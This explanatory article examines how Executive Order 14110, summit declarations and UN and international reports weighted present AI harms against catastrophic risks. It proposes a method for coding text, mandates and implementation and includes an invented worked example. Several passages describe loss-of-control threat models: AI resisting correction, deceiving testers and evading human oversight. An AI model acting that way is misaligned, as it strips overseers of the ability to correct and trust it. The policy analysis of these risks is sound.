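# Present and Catastrophic AI Risks in the Same Document: How Government Orders and International Reports Weighted Them

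## The dispute over present and catastrophic AI harms, and the documents that took up both

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already harm people, and many researchers think that later systems could kill large numbers of people or escape human control. In 2023 governments and international bodies began to address both problems in the same documents: a US president's order to federal agencies, then summit declarations, scientific reports and the work of two United Nations bodies. Critics had already been arguing for months about whether concern about catastrophe would draw attention away from present harms.

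Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud, sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people) and wrongful denial of benefits. In one well-known case, the Dutch tax authority relied on risk profiles created with AI, wrongly accused families of fraud and demanded large sums back. This pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty, as Brauner and Chan (2023) recount in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*.

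A catastrophic risk is a possible future event, caused or enabled by AI, that would kill very many people or permanently disempower humanity. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes to such an event. One is through accidents and misuse. In 2022 researchers showed that an AI system built to design medicines could just as easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some of them possibly deadlier than the known ones. These were only designs on a computer, but it would be catastrophic if a small group used similar methods and cheap gene synthesis to make and release a pathogen worse than any in nature.

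The other route is loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The argument is roughly that designers find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so a very capable system may pursue something else. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and gathers resources, so it would tend to resist correction. If it were also much better than people at planning and persuasion, it might succeed.

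Many writers speak of "existential" risk instead, often without defining it, and Swoboda and colleagues restrict that word to human extinction. Catastrophic risk is broader and would include a pandemic that killed a hundred million people but that humanity survived. Many other harms, such as mass unemployment ten years from now, are neither present nor catastrophic in this sense.

Joint framing means treating present harms and catastrophic risks as parts of one policy problem in one document.

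### The letters and the editorial of 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The letter was an early example of a document that addressed present and catastrophic harms together. Four questions near the top concern machine-made propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control of civilisation. The requests to policymakers are just as mixed, ranging from watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm to the tracking of large pools of computing power.

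The letter's first footnote cites "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of ever larger language models. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily M. Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied on 31 March. They endorsed several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, as Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They wanted more attention on the exploitation of workers, data theft, synthetic media that reinforces existing power structures, and the concentration of power in fewer hands. Coldewey (2023), in *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter*, also quotes their call for regulation that makes companies disclose their training data and model architectures and holds them accountable for what their products produce.

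So the two camps were closer on policy than their tone suggests. The letter mentioned present harms, and its critics did not deny it. They objected to the emphasis and to a description of AI as a "powerful digital mind", which they thought hid the companies behind it. The DAIR Institute, Gebru's research group, posted the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* with a summary that attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

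Two months later, the catastrophic side published a much shorter statement. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a single sentence that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and set that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence does not mention present harms. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) calls it crucial to address the damage people already feel, but far fewer people read a press release than a one-line statement.

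Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan answered the next day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They wrote that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe everyone out, they argued, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. In June more than 150 researchers and practitioners signed a counter-statement on present harms, including algorithms that deny people life-saving health care. They argued that policymakers already had tools to address these harms and should use them, according to VentureBeat in *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

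At the end of that month, the editors of the scientific journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price (2023), a philosopher who formerly directed two Cambridge centres on AI and catastrophic risk, quotes the line in a rebuttal, *Big Bang, Low Bar*. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors objected that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations, which brings companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also objected that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and shuts other people out.

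### The distraction argument and the replies to it

These critics share the distraction argument, the claim that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention and resources away from present harms. They focus on different groups, however. Crawford and Calo, in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, worry about what researchers study. Mitchell was concerned with the people affected, and told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema, is about governments. It cites Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, with its mandate centred on extreme and hypothetical risks, and concludes that political energy in several jurisdictions "clusters around future, speculative systems".

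Many people who make this argument also say that AI companies benefit when the public discusses how powerful their products might become, because the discussion advertises the products and keeps the debate off the companies' current practices. Bender was still making this case in a BBC article of April 2026, which the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab summarised in *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*. This claim about motive is separate from the claim that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Such talk could have that effect even if everyone who engaged in it were sincere, and a company could hope for a distraction and fail to get one.

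Swoboda and colleagues examine the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from real harms. According to this argument, the distraction comes through four effects: hype and investment increase, executives dominate policy discussion while pressing for self-regulation, corporations steer debate toward the future, and politicians legislate for systems that do not exist yet. For each effect, a critic has to show that it occurs, that talk of catastrophe caused it, and that it takes something away from work on present harms. It is easy to skip the question of cause. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, while fear of catastrophe was also growing, but the release of ChatGPT is the simpler explanation of both. Swoboda and colleagues judge the argument largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which is a reason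 to check their reasoning but not to dismiss it.

The usual answer to the distraction argument, given by people on both sides of the dispute, is that governments can address both present and catastrophic harms. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which the Future of Life Institute published within days of the letter, listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers among the institute's concerns and added, "These are not mutually exclusive challenges." Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser who had signed the June counter-statement, also wrote that present harms and uncertain future hazards both warrant urgent attention.

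Brauner and Chan, who helped collect signatures for the extinction statement, expand on this reply by arguing that the two kinds of harm have common causes. One is that developers cannot yet make systems behave reliably as intended. Their example is a hospital algorithm that was supposed to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but used past spending as a stand-in for need. Because hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, the algorithm discriminated against them, although nobody intended it to. A much more capable system with a badly specified goal would have the same defect and could do far more damage. Another common cause is competition, which rewards companies for releasing products before checking them. If they are right, some measures help with both kinds of harm. Independent audits, for example, have already exposed bias in facial recognition and might one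 day catch a system that is evading human control. A clause that requires such an audit is a shared provision, meaning one that serves both agendas.

Price argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price offers that rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from a technology that might threaten the human species. Someone who wants to set the catastrophic risk aside would therefore need to be extraordinarily sure that it is tiny, and in Price's view *Nature*'s editors had shown no such certainty.

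All this makes a good case against ignoring either kind of harm, but the reply "address both" leaves open how much of a budget, a staff or a parliamentary session each should get. An office with ten investigators could put nine on biological weapons and one on discrimination, or the reverse, and its director could truthfully claim to be addressing both either way. Price concedes that time and money are finite and that someone has to choose, and takes this as a reason to plan the work jointly, but gives no rule for dividing it. Brauner and Chan grant that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction, and Swoboda and colleagues allow for some trade-offs. For example, cleaning bias and toxicity out of training data may matter a great deal for present harms but do little about a system that pursues the wrong goal.

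Some later contributions are openly about how much attention each kind of risk should get. *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, which the Washington think tank Brookings published after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, argues that policymakers need to understand the existential threat but should spend "the bulk of their time and energy" on more urgent risks. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch has moved to a similar position. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence receives. These positions are harder to answer than the *Nature* editorial was, because neither denies that both kinds of risk are real.

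The disagreement about shares is at least partly factual. Researchers have since run experiments on whether reading about catastrophe lowers people's concern about present harms. Official documents offer another kind of evidence, and people have already drawn opposite conclusions from them. The *Noema* essay describes governments as preoccupied with speculative systems, while Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's executive order covers bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. Both observations can be accurate, because the topics a document covers may reveal very little about what it required anyone to do.

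### What an order, an assessment and a declaration can make happen

The kind of document strongly affects what anyone has to do. A mandate here means a task or power that a document assigns to a named body, along with any deadline, legal force and money attached to it. A binding duty is a mandate that the body is legally obliged to carry out, unlike encouragement or guidance.

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to the federal agencies. It can require them to draft a rule or report on a risk by a set date, for example, and officials must comply as far as existing law allows. It cannot appropriate money, which only Congress can do, and it can bind private companies only through powers that Congress has already granted. The next president can revoke an order with a signature, as happened to Executive Order 14110, the Biden order on AI, less than fifteen months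 after it was issued.

In a scientific assessment, a group of experts summarises what research shows about a technology and its risks. The International AI Safety Report and the reports of the UN Scientific Panel are examples. An assessment obliges nobody to act, so it has an effect only if somebody with power uses it. It can give officials in many countries the same facts and vocabulary, and make it harder for a minister to plead ignorance of a risk. Its wording may also matter. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, complains that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and predicts that policies based on the report will overlook them too.

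Advisory reports and summit declarations lie between the two. An advisory report contains recommendations, and a declaration contains legally non-binding political commitments between governments. When the UN's advisory body on AI delivered its final report in September 2024, António Guterres, then Secretary-General, used the video message *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'* to support the recommendations and call on member states to be bold, but the decision lay with the states. They took up one proposal, for an international scientific panel, and its 40 members published a preliminary report in July 2026. A recommendation can become an institution only after governments agree on a separate mandate for it.

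The main documents, by date:

- 30 October 2023: Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order to US agencies on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025.
- 1 November 2023: the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI summit, in the United Kingdom.
- 21 May 2024: the Seoul Declaration, from the second summit, in South Korea.
- 19 September 2024: *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN advisory body.
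- 29 January 2025: the first full International AI Safety Report, after an interim version in May 2024.
- 11 February 2025: the statement of the Paris summit.
- 3 February 2026: the second International AI Safety Report.
- February 2026: the declaration of the New Delhi summit.
- 1 July 2026: the preliminary report of the UN Scientific Panel.

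## How to measure the weight a document gives each kind of harm

The weight a document gives a harm can show in its text, in the tasks it assigns, and in the work officials later do. These often differ. A government might fill most of an order with passages on discrimination and fraud, attach its only deadlines to biological weapons, and then miss every deadline. Someone who had read only the text would disagree with someone who had read only the deadlines about that government's priorities, and both would have evidence. It therefore makes sense to measure text, mandates and implementation separately, because there is no good way to decide how many paragraphs should count as much as one deadline in a combined score.

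No published scheme fully measures the weight a document gives each kind of harm, but several handle parts of the task well. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University keeps AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies that human annotators tag by theme. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) kept a line-by-line tracker of Executive Order 14110 and explained its counting in *By the Numbers* (2023). Researchers at MIT have used a language model to rate about a thousand of AGORA's documents by the risks they cover.

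### Step one: the text

The analyst divides the document into provisions and codes each one as "present" or "catastrophic", according to the kind of harm it targets, or as "shared" if it serves both agendas. Many provisions fit none of these codes. Stanford HAI counted 150 requirements in Order 14110, and 21 of them were about hiring AI specialists into government. The analyst should code such provisions as "other", leave them out of the comparison, and report how many there were.

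The choice of unit can change the result. Counting words is easy but gives more weight to technical detail, and a page of definitions and computing thresholds may protect people less than a one-line ban. Counting provisions better reflects what the document asks people to do, but the coder has to decide where each provision begins and ends. For example, Stanford HAI's tracker uses one row for the instruction that NIST, the US standards agency, write guidelines for safe AI. That row includes a guide to generative AI, a guide to secure software and an initiative on testing, which another coder could reasonably count as three tasks. GAO (2025), the audit office of the US Congress, put the order's total at "over 100 requirements", while Stanford counted 150. GAO may simply have rounded loosely, but a different unit could also explain the difference.

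A workable rule is to count each task assigned to each addressee as one provision, then recalculate each kind of harm's share using word counts. If the two sets of shares are similar, the choice of unit made little difference, but if they differ a lot, the analyst should publish both.

It is harder to decide whether to classify harms as present or catastrophic by their timing or by their severity. Timing is easier to check, because the analyst can look for documented cases, and it fits the distraction argument, which contrasts people whom AI is hurting now with people it might hurt later. But codes based on timing go out of date. A clause on AI-assisted hacking might have described a future harm when it was written and a present one three years later. Severity is more stable and closer to what worries people about catastrophe, but it depends on forecasts that experts dispute. Scheuerman (2021),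 who studied harmful content online, treats scale and urgency as separate dimensions of a harm, and the same approach works here. The analyst records whether the harm already occurs and how bad the event would be, then derives the code from both answers. Future harms that fall short of catastrophe, such as mass unemployment, go into a small separate category.

Shared provisions cause the most disputes. The definition of red-teaming in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) covers structured tests for discriminatory outputs as well as for risks from misuse, so a duty to run such tests is plainly shared. For less obvious cases, the analyst can ask whether someone who cared only about present harms would want the clause, and whether someone who cared only about catastrophe would. These questions alone would count too many clauses as shared,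 since both people would probably welcome better-trained officials. The clause, or a definition it relies on, should also name or clearly imply both kinds of harm.

The analyst should code each provision rather than each topic, because a topic such as cybersecurity can include both kinds of harm. A clause on scam emails addresses a present harm, and a clause on attacks that could black out a country for weeks addresses a catastrophic risk. A general duty to secure computer networks addresses both, so it is coded as shared. The analyst reports shared provisions separately, along with how the result would change if they were all counted under one kind of harm.

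AGORA can supply some of the data. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, annotators divide most documents into segments and decide which of 77 tags apply to each, and a second annotator checks the work. The tags cover risk factors, harms, governance strategies, incentives and areas of application, but none of them records timing or scale. The tag for harm to physical health, for example, covers death, injury and shortened lifespan. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, illustrates it with a rule on testing a medical device that detects gastrointestinal lesions. A rule against engineered pandemics would get the same tag. An analyst can therefore use AGORA to sort segments by subject but has to add the present and catastrophic codes by hand.

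Published content analyses also separate brief mentions from serious treatment. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 proposed and enacted US federal documents. A document scores 1 on a risk if it never mentions it, 2 if it mentions it briefly without specific measures, and 3 if it includes explicit measures, usually in a paragraph or more. Breadth is the share of documents that score at least 2, and depth is the share of those that score 3. Unfair discrimination appears in 87 documents, 37 of which (43%) treat it in depth. AI systems that pursue their own goals appear in 38, 10 of which (26%) treat them in depth. Federal drafters mentioned discrimination more often and, when they did, were more likely to include explicit measures. The method suits a survey of hundreds of texts but is too coarse for a single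 document. Hung and colleagues also acknowledge that their totals count a narrow bill as much as a major executive order.

A share alone is also not enough to judge whether a harm gets the right amount of space. To help judge this, Hung and colleagues compared coverage with 272 experts' ratings of how vulnerable each economic sector is. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, then subtracted the share of documents on a given risk that mentioned the sector. A sector with the highest possible rating that appears in 20% of the documents has a gap of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. But the two numbers measure different things, and almost every sector shows a gap because few documents mention every sector, so Hung and colleagues treat the results as a ranking. The same caution applies to comparing a 60% share of an order with a survey of which AI risks worry people most.

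Coders also disagree with each other. Arnold and colleagues gave 21 documents to two pairs of annotators and measured agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance, on which 1 is perfect. Overall agreement was 0.83, but some tags scored as low as 0.43. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies acknowledge AI risks, pairs of human coders scored between 0.43 and 0.72 on a similar statistic, even when judging only whether a passage acknowledged any AI risk. The language model agreed with the humans better than they agreed with each other (0.64 to 0.88).

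Labelers tend to agree less when categories are finer. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) compared a model's labels on company reports with a human's by dividing the number of labels both chose by the number either chose. Agreement was 0.73 for broad types of mention and 0.33 for ten categories of risk. Some of the disagreement arose because the model found valid labels that the human had missed. The drop in agreement is a reason to use a few broad categories.

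A language model can do a first pass, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative found that its model tended to count a risk as covered whenever a document contained general language about governance. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from Georgetown's CSET, describes the pilot for that work, which compared five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. It is safer to have two people code every provision, quote the words that justify each code, and publish the cases on which they disagreed.

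### Step two: the mandates

The analyst then records who must carry out each provision, what they must do, by when, and with what legal force and funding. The Stanford HAI tracker is the best model for most of this. It has columns for the responsible agency, supporting agencies, the full wording of the task and the deadline. It also labels tasks "time-boxed" if they have a completion date, "open-ended" if they have none, and "ongoing" if they require repeated or continuous work.

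Deadlines deserve a column because they seem to affect whether agencies carry out a task. In earlier research on AI orders, Stanford researchers found that agencies carried out tasks with deadlines at a considerably higher rate than tasks without them. They add that the difference may lie partly in what outsiders can verify, since a report due in June is easier to check for than a continuing effort to "prioritize" something.

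Legal force needs more than a yes-or-no code. "Shall publish" and "shall consider" both create binding duties, but the first requires a visible result, while an official can fulfil the second by considering a rule and deciding against it. Either duty can appear close to mere encouragement. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) summarises a passage on critical infrastructure in which White House officials were to coordinate with agencies to consider making safety guidelines mandatory, while the order only encouraged independent regulators to take part. AGORA's tags do not capture these differences. Its evaluation tag, for example, applies to text "requiring, encouraging, etc." the testing of AI systems.

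It also matters whom a provision addresses. A president may order a minister to make companies report something. The minister then has a duty at once, but the companies have one only after the minister acts. The analyst should record both duties but count the provision once. Noting how far a body's authority extends also helps, because a regulator for a single industry and an office with authority over the whole economy look identical in a simple count of mandates. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) records whether a government created a body specifically for AI and whether its AI mandate covers every sector or only one.

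Stanford's tracker has no column for money, which is a serious gap. The order required the Department of Energy to carry out its plan for testing AI models only as far as "available appropriations" allowed, so how much of the plan it could carry out depended on Congress. Offices with similar titles can also have very different budgets. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, by Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, reports that US agencies requested an average of about $270,000 for their chief AI officers, excluding the Defense Department, which proposed $435 million for its Chief Digital and AI Officer. A count of mandates would treat these offices as equal. The analyst should record how much each body requested, received and spent, and leave any unpublished figure blank.

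The column for binding duties will normally be empty for a scientific assessment or a summit declaration, but this doesn't show how seriously its writers took either harm. The analyst can still record voluntary commitments and any body that the signatories agreed to set up, but should compare binding duties only among documents that can create them.

### Step three: implementation

The next step is to record what people actually did, including the output, its date, and whether it was on time. Claims of completion need checking. Stanford's tracker has separate columns for the status reported by the White House, the status reported by the responsible agency, and the status that outsiders can verify. In Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), a task counts as "implemented" only if there is public evidence of full completion apart from the White House's fact sheet. A task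 that agencies have partly finished, or that requires continuing work, is "in progress", and one without conclusive evidence is "not verifiably implemented". At the first check, the White House claimed that 21 of the tasks due were complete, but Stanford could confirm only 11 as fully done.

Agencies may have carried out some of the tasks rated "not verifiably implemented", which can bias a comparison between the two kinds of harm. They have good reasons to keep some security work secret. Stanford HAI accepts, for example, that publishing assessments of how AI might endanger critical infrastructure could help an attacker. A guide on housing discrimination, by contrast, is of little use unless officials publish it. Work on catastrophic risk may therefore look less complete than it is. An analyst can limit this bias by reporting unverifiable tasks separately for each kind of harm, instead of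 counting them as failures.

A task completed promptly can also overstate a document's effect, because officials sometimes assign work that an agency has already begun. Stanford HAI suggests this as one explanation for the order's short deadlines. Recording when the work started helps identify results that the document did not cause.

The last entry should say whether, after a change of government, a measure is still in force, has been replaced, has a new purpose or has ended. Stanford's researchers stopped updating their tracker after the order's repeal, and its status entries end in June 2024, so the analyst has to supply this information. An office's name is poor evidence of what happened, because an office can keep its name after dropping half its work or carry on much as before without it. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026)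 reports a discussion in which policy specialists observed that institutions can change roles, as when a safety institute shifts from studying future risks toward enforcement.

### An invented example

Suppose a government issues the order below. All of its provisions and numbers are invented. "Must" marks a binding duty and "should" marks encouragement.

| Provision | Code | Binding |
|---|---|---|
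| The labour ministry must require bias audits of hiring software | Present | Yes |
| Banks should warn customers about cloned voices | Present | No |
| Social media platforms should remove sexual deepfakes quickly | Present | No |
| Welfare offices should have a person review each automated refusal | Present | No |
| Police forces should publish the error rates of their facial recognition | Present | No |
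| Employers should consult staff before monitoring them with AI | Present | No |
| Developers must report whether their largest models could help make biological weapons | Catastrophic | Yes |
| Companies that make DNA to order must screen orders for dangerous sequences | Catastrophic | Yes |
| The AI safety institute must test new models for discriminatory output and for help with weapons | Shared | Yes |
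| Hospitals and power companies should follow guidance on AI-assisted cyberattacks | Shared | No |

Six of the ten provisions are present, two are catastrophic and two are shared. Four are binding: one present, two catastrophic and one shared. Present harms thus have 60% of the text and 25% of the binding duties. The shares change when the analyst assigns the shared provisions differently:

| Treatment of shared provisions | Present share of text | Catastrophic share of text | Present share of duties | Catastrophic share of duties |
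|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 60% | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| All to present | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| All to catastrophic | 60% | 40% | 25% | 75% |
| Half to each | 70% | 30% | 37.5% | 62.5% |

An advocate could choose a row to support either side, so the findings worth reporting are the ones that hold in every row. Present harms lead in the text, and catastrophic risks lead or tie in the binding duties.

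However, which kind of harm gets more of the text depends on whether one counts provisions or words. If each provision on present harms has 100 words, each one on catastrophic risks has 400, and each one covering both has 200, the order has 1,800 words. Present harms then get 600 words (33%) and catastrophic risks get 800 (44%).

Suppose officials meet all four duties, although the labour ministry is four months late, and a new government then revokes the order. The reporting and DNA screening duties lapse. The bias audits continue because the ministry had issued them as a formal regulation, which stays in force after the order is revoked. The safety institute also continues, but under a new name and with instructions to test only for help with weapons. Two measures remain: one addresses present risks, and the other, which began as shared between present and catastrophic risks, now addresses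 only catastrophic ones. A reader could not have predicted this from the order's text or the list of duties.

### Common errors and how they show

Judging a document by its title or preamble is a common mistake. Order 14110, for example, opens by naming fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation and the displacement of workers, and mentions larger harms only as "risks to national security". Some pages later, its definition of a dual-use foundation model covers help with weapons of mass destruction and the evasion of human control. An analysis that makes this mistake quotes only the opening paragraphs, and its quotations contain no addressee or date. AGORA's annotators guard against it by tagging only operative text, meaning text with practical effect, and flagging preambles as non-operative. Preambles are still worth coding separately, because the distraction argument is partly about public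 attention, and far more people hear a document's opening lines than read its clauses on reporting.

Another mistake is to count encouragement as duty. It is usually hard to notice because the analyst has used a verb such as "addresses" or "covers", which applies equally to a ban and a request. A reader can tell the two apart by asking what would happen to an addressee who did nothing. In the invented order, an analyst who called all ten provisions "requirements" would report that 60% of the requirements concerned present harms, even though five of those six provisions impose no duty.

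A count of zero does not show that a government rejected a concern, because older and more general laws may already cover the harm. AGORA, for instance, leaves out the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 because the act's drafters were not writing about AI, although it can apply to a discriminatory algorithm. For the same reason, Hung and colleagues warn that thin coverage in their documents does not prove that a risk lacks regulation. Ignoring this probably makes present harms look more neglected than they are, since laws on discrimination, fraud and consumer protection predate modern AI by decades. To infer rejection, an analyst needs further evidence, such as an earlier draft with a passage on the harm that the drafters later removed. Without such evidence, the analyst can conclude only that the document added nothing on that harm.

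Finally, analysts err by classing all fraud or all cyberattacks as either present or catastrophic. The taxonomy that MIT's researchers use has one category for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and another that combines cyberattacks with weapons and mass harm. Whether an analyst labels that combined category "present" or "catastrophic", a clause on ordinary malware will be counted as the same kind of harm as one on nerve agents. Of the federal documents that Hung and colleagues studied, 112 mention something in the combined category, so the choice of label could shift a large part of the total. A large change in the result when a single category is relabeled is the sign of this error, which analysts can correct by coding the individual clauses. Even careful researchers can mix up the two categories. An appendix to the study by Hung and colleagues prints the definition of each under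 the other's name, so a coder who relied on it would file a romance scam under weapons and mass harm.

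## What Executive Order 14110 said and whom it bound

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, two days before the first AI summit opened in Britain. Tim Fist wrote that it "tries to include something for everyone", in one of several researchers' responses that CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank on national security, published that day. The order mentions nearly every harm that either side of the 2023 dispute had raised. Most of its clauses name an official who had to act, so readers can compare what the order covered with what it required.

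### Eight principles and eight sections

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) starts with a list of harms, of which only the last, risks to national security, could include a catastrophe. The words "catastrophic" and "existential" do not appear in the order.

The order sets out eight principles: AI must be safe and secure, and policy should promote innovation and competition, support workers, advance civil rights, protect consumers, protect privacy, manage the government's own use of AI, and keep the United States in the lead abroad. The principles on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy are mainly about present harms. The civil-rights principle has the strongest language, and says that AI has already deepened discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare. The safety principle is only partly about present harms. It names biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure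 as sources of pressing security risks, but also promises labels for AI-generated content, which would mostly help against deepfakes and fraud.

Each principle has its own operative section, numbered 4 to 11. The table below gives each section's approximate share of the eight sections' combined length and its number of tasks in *EO on AI*. That spreadsheet, by the consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen, lists the order's tasks with their lead agencies and deadlines.

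| Section | Subject | Share of length | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Safety and security | 31% | 28 |
| 5 | Innovation and competition | 18% | 18 |
| 6 | Workers | 3% | 5 |
| 7 | Equity and civil rights | 11% | 12 |
| 8 | Consumers, patients, passengers and students | 10% | 10 |
| 9 | Privacy | 3% | 5 |
| 10 | Federal government's use of AI | 19% | 26 |
| 11 | Leadership abroad | 5% | 7 |

Public Citizen counts 112 tasks in total, including one for a White House council that coordinated the work. Stanford HAI counts 150, partly because it lists separately some tasks that Public Citizen combines, such as reports on AI models and reports on computing clusters. Public Citizen also leaves out at least one task, a health department programme to record clinical errors caused by AI, so its counts are approximate.

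Section 4 is the longest, but much of it has little to do with catastrophe. It also covers labelling synthetic content, preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, a report on cybersecurity for banks, and pilot projects that use AI to find flaws in government software. Section 10 deals with harm even less than its title suggests, since 14 of its 26 tasks concern hiring and training staff.

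Coded one by one, about 33 of Public Citizen's rows concern present harms, 12 concern catastrophic risks, and 13 concern both, mostly because they cover cybersecurity or critical infrastructure in general. Two concern possible future job losses, and the remaining 52 deal with matters such as visas, patents, research grants and recruitment. Another coder would classify some rows differently, but present harms would still lead by 33 to 25 if all the shared rows were counted as catastrophic risks.

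The lead of present harms is less certain when measured by length. They take up roughly 30% of the operative text, catastrophic risks 15%, and shared provisions a little less than 15%. If all the shared text is counted toward catastrophic risks, the two are about equal.

Stanford HAI found that 90% of the tasks in the order's safety section had deadlines, compared with 64% in the civil-rights section and 50% in the sections on workers and privacy. It suggests two plausible reasons: the White House urgently wanted information about security risks, and civil rights and privacy need continuing work, which a single deadline does not suit.

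### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

The order's most demanding provisions for companies apply to dual-use foundation models. Such a model must be trained on broad data, be usable in a wide range of contexts, and have at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It will also generally learn by self-supervision, predicting parts of its data from other parts without human labels.

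All this described many large language models in 2023. What sets a dual-use model apart is that it performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or that someone could easily modify it to do so. The order gives three examples of the danger:

- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
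- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in many different targets;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The list follows the words "such as," so other dangers could also qualify a model. Safeguards do not exempt a model. One that could give substantial help with nerve agents meets the definition even if the chatbot built on it refuses to discuss them. This makes sense because people can remove safeguards, especially once a developer has posted the model's weights (its trained parameters) online. The order did not restrict such releases, but it required the Commerce Department to consult the public about them and report to the president within 270 days.

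The third example is loss of control. A model that behaved well during tests while concealing what it would do afterwards would fit it, as would one that disguised its actions from the people monitoring it. The order put this danger beside nuclear weapons in 2023, when many people still considered it science fiction, but did very little about it. The closest it came to a specific measure was requiring companies to report any tests they had run on whether a model could replicate itself or spread. Among catastrophic risks, the order gave far more weight to misuse than to loss of control. Weapons have their own subsection, with a report to the president, a study by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, and a programme to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

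### The reporting duty and its thresholds

The order gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, dual-use foundation models. Its legal basis for this was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. This helps explain why the order uses wording that could also apply to goods such as steel or vaccines, giving the purpose of the reports as the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI".

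Companies would have to keep the government informed about their current and planned training of such models and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They would also have to report who held the model weights and how they guarded them. They would have to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour or other flaws, and describe what they had done in response. NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover and exploit software flaws, use tools to influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself.

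The word "any" is important because the order required a company to hand over the results of tests it had run, but did not clearly require it to run them. The order also did not specify what should happen if the results were alarming. Within days of the signing, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25* noted that the duty gave the government a view of AI development but did not oblige companies to adopt adequate safety practices. Paul Scharre of CNAS was more optimistic, writing that the reports and NIST's standards together would ensure rigorous testing before release. The text supports the more cautious reading. A company that reported that its model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, and then released it, would have complied with this part of the order. Scharre's colleague Fist thought it unclear whether the government could use its existing powers to block such a release.

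The order used computing power as a stand-in for danger because developers can estimate how much a training run will need before they know for sure whether the model will be dangerous. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

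An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. If eight billion people each did one operation every second, they would need about 400 million years to perform 10^26 of them.

The order's other threshold, for computing clusters, gives a more practical sense of scale. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, housed in one data centre and linked by very fast networks, also had to report it. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the threshold for general models in

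10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

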